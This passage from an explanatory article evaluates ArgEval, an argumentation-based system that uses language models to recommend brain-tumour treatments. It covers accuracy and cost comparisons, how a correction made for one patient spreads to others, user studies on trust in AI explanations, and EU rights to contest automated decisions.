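| ArgEval, neutral start | 69.10–84.85 | 78.86–88.18 | 0.9–4.1 | 0.6–2.0 |
| ArgEval, estimated start | 44.32–69.23 | 62.84–76.94 | 0.9–4.5 | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval's best version was 1.9 percentage points ahead of the direct answer with Qwen3-30B and 2.9 points behind it with gpt-oss-20b. The settings made a much larger difference, including one that gave the model a checklist of questions, such as whether the patient has any contraindications. With gpt-oss-20b and a neutral start, the checklist raised the match rate by 11 points for graphs with one layer of arguments and lowered it by 15 for graphs with two. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to choose between the versions. The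 paper gives only one result for each version, so some of the variation may come from chance differences in the general graphs the model wrote.

Estimating the starting score lowered ArgEval's match rate in all eight comparisons, by about 15 points on average. The model makes this estimate before it receives any patient's details. A treatment that works well in general therefore starts with a high score, and may keep it even for a patient who should not have that treatment. The match rate of the adapted ArgLLM, which receives the patient's details first, fell by about two points.

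ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it uses less computation. Its best Qwen version used 2.7 million input tokens and 1.4 million output tokens, compared with 17.8 million and 5.4 million for the direct method. Once it has built the general graphs, ArgEval needs the language model only to extract each patient's details. The direct method used a separate request for each combination of patient and treatment, and repeated the guideline passages every time. Covering all nine treatments in one request would probably have narrowed the gap.

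The match rate is a lenient measure because the score ranges accepted for the three labels overlap. "Recommended" matches scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" matches 0.25 to 0.75 and "not recommended" matches 0 to 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a program that scored every treatment 0.5 would match every label. This could favour ArgEval with a neutral start, which returns 0.5 whenever none of a treatment's arguments apply.

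The researchers also scored how well each method ranked the treatments, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ArgEval version with the highest match rate scored 0.977, compared with 0.953 for a direct answer from the same model. The overlapping ranges therefore don't fully explain that version's good result.

### A correction that reached other patients

To test whether a correction carries over, Dejl, Williams and Toni chose a middling version of ArgEval, with a match rate of 80.09%. They examined its recommendations for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The system ranked surgery and a high-dose course of radiotherapy above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug. Of the three, only temozolomide was suitable for this patient.

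The radiotherapy graph already contained two correct objections that elderly patients usually do better with a lower dose. Four supporting arguments outweighed them, mainly because the patient was in good general condition. The researchers slightly raised the objections' scores and lowered those of the supporting arguments, which brought the treatment's score just below 0.5.

The mistake about surgery had a different cause. The graph contained the right objections, but the model had not identified that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts the model has to extract, and it then extracted both correctly.

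These changes raised the match rate for all 360 patients to 87.84%, or about 251 more matching labels. The same model did about as well when it answered directly, matching three fewer labels.

Under DF-QuAD, the new scores cannot raise the strength of high-dose radiotherapy for any patient, as long as the extracted facts stay the same. The effect of the clearer descriptions on other patients is not guaranteed, because it depends on the language model.

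Even a score change in the right direction can affect the wrong patients. Suppose a treatment has a supporting argument with a score of 0.7 that applies to everyone in good condition, and an attacking argument with a score of 0.6 that applies only to the elderly. From a neutral starting score, the treatment's strength is 0.55 for a fit elderly patient and 0.85 for a fit younger one. Either raising the attacking argument to 0.8 or lowering the supporting argument to 0.5 reduces the elderly patient's result to 0.45, but only the second change also affects the younger patient, whose result falls to 0.75.

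Correcting many cases at once is probably harder in practice than in this test. A third of the imaginary patients have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or older, so a correction about either group affects many labels. The labels come from fixed rules, whereas real patients differ in ways that the rules leave out. The researchers also had no separate test set, and they report the effects of a correction based on only one patient. Corrections based on another patient might have helped less or made other recommendations worse.

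A mistaken correction would spread as widely as a good one. Before saving a change, a hospital could list all past patients whose recommendations the change would alter and ask a specialist to check the new recommendations. Making this list would take little computation with ArgEval, because changing a score only requires recalculating the graphs.

### Do people make better decisions with arguments?

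The papers on ArgLLMs, ArgLLM-App and ArgEval report no tests with users. Vasileiou and colleagues list several questions that such tests should answer, including how easily people can find and correct mistakes and whether checking the arguments takes longer than working alone.

Some evidence comes from a study of ordinary written explanations, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Participants judged whether AI answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems were correct. They had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the results in per cent.

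| What participants saw with the answer | Correct judgments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 58.3 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 60.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. People who saw the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgments overall, but mainly because they accepted more of the right answers. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so these differences are uncertain. The 6.6-point gap between seeing both sides and seeing no explanation has a margin of error of about 10 points, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

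Arguments on both sides may be less useful to people who already know the subject. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, 80.0% of judgments were correct without an explanation and 61.5% were correct with arguments on both sides. These figures come from a small part of the data, but doctors who use a system like ArgEval would often believe they know the answer too.

The study also shows how corrections could reduce accuracy. Suppose an AI system gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and users reverse every decision they think is wrong. If they did so at the same rates as the study's participants who saw both sides, they would correct about 11 of the 20 wrong decisions but also reverse 26 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy would fall from 80% to about 65%. Specialists should do better in their own field, but finding out how much better would require a test.

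*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) found that people can feel they understand a medical explanation without knowing what its numbers mean. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students saw explanations of an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. The explanations did not use argumentation frameworks, but they measured each symptom's contribution in two ways that resemble the Shapley values and removal contributions described earlier.

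Participants rated their understanding from 0 to 10. On average, the public gave 6.55 to the removal explanations in text form and 5.62 to the Shapley charts, while the students gave them 6.73 and 6.18. But when participants had to choose which of four descriptions explained the percentages correctly, their estimated success rates were only 24% to 39% across both methods, compared with 25% for guessing. Systems that expect people to edit such numbers may therefore be relying on an understanding that many people don't have.

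Rago and colleagues measured understanding and trust, not whether the explanations led to better medical decisions. Palod and colleagues measured the quality of judgments, but their participants saw plain text without scores and could not edit it. So neither study shows whether people make better decisions with an argumentation framework they can correct.

### What EU law requires

EU law gives people some rights to contest and understand automated decisions, but it does not require argumentation frameworks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract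 after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be. Publishing DF-QuAD and a list of base scores would therefore probably not satisfy the court. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers certain harmful decisions based on high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for these areas until December 2027 at the latest, which could also delay the article's practical effect. Software that recommends treatments usually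 counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, a category that Article 86 does not cover.
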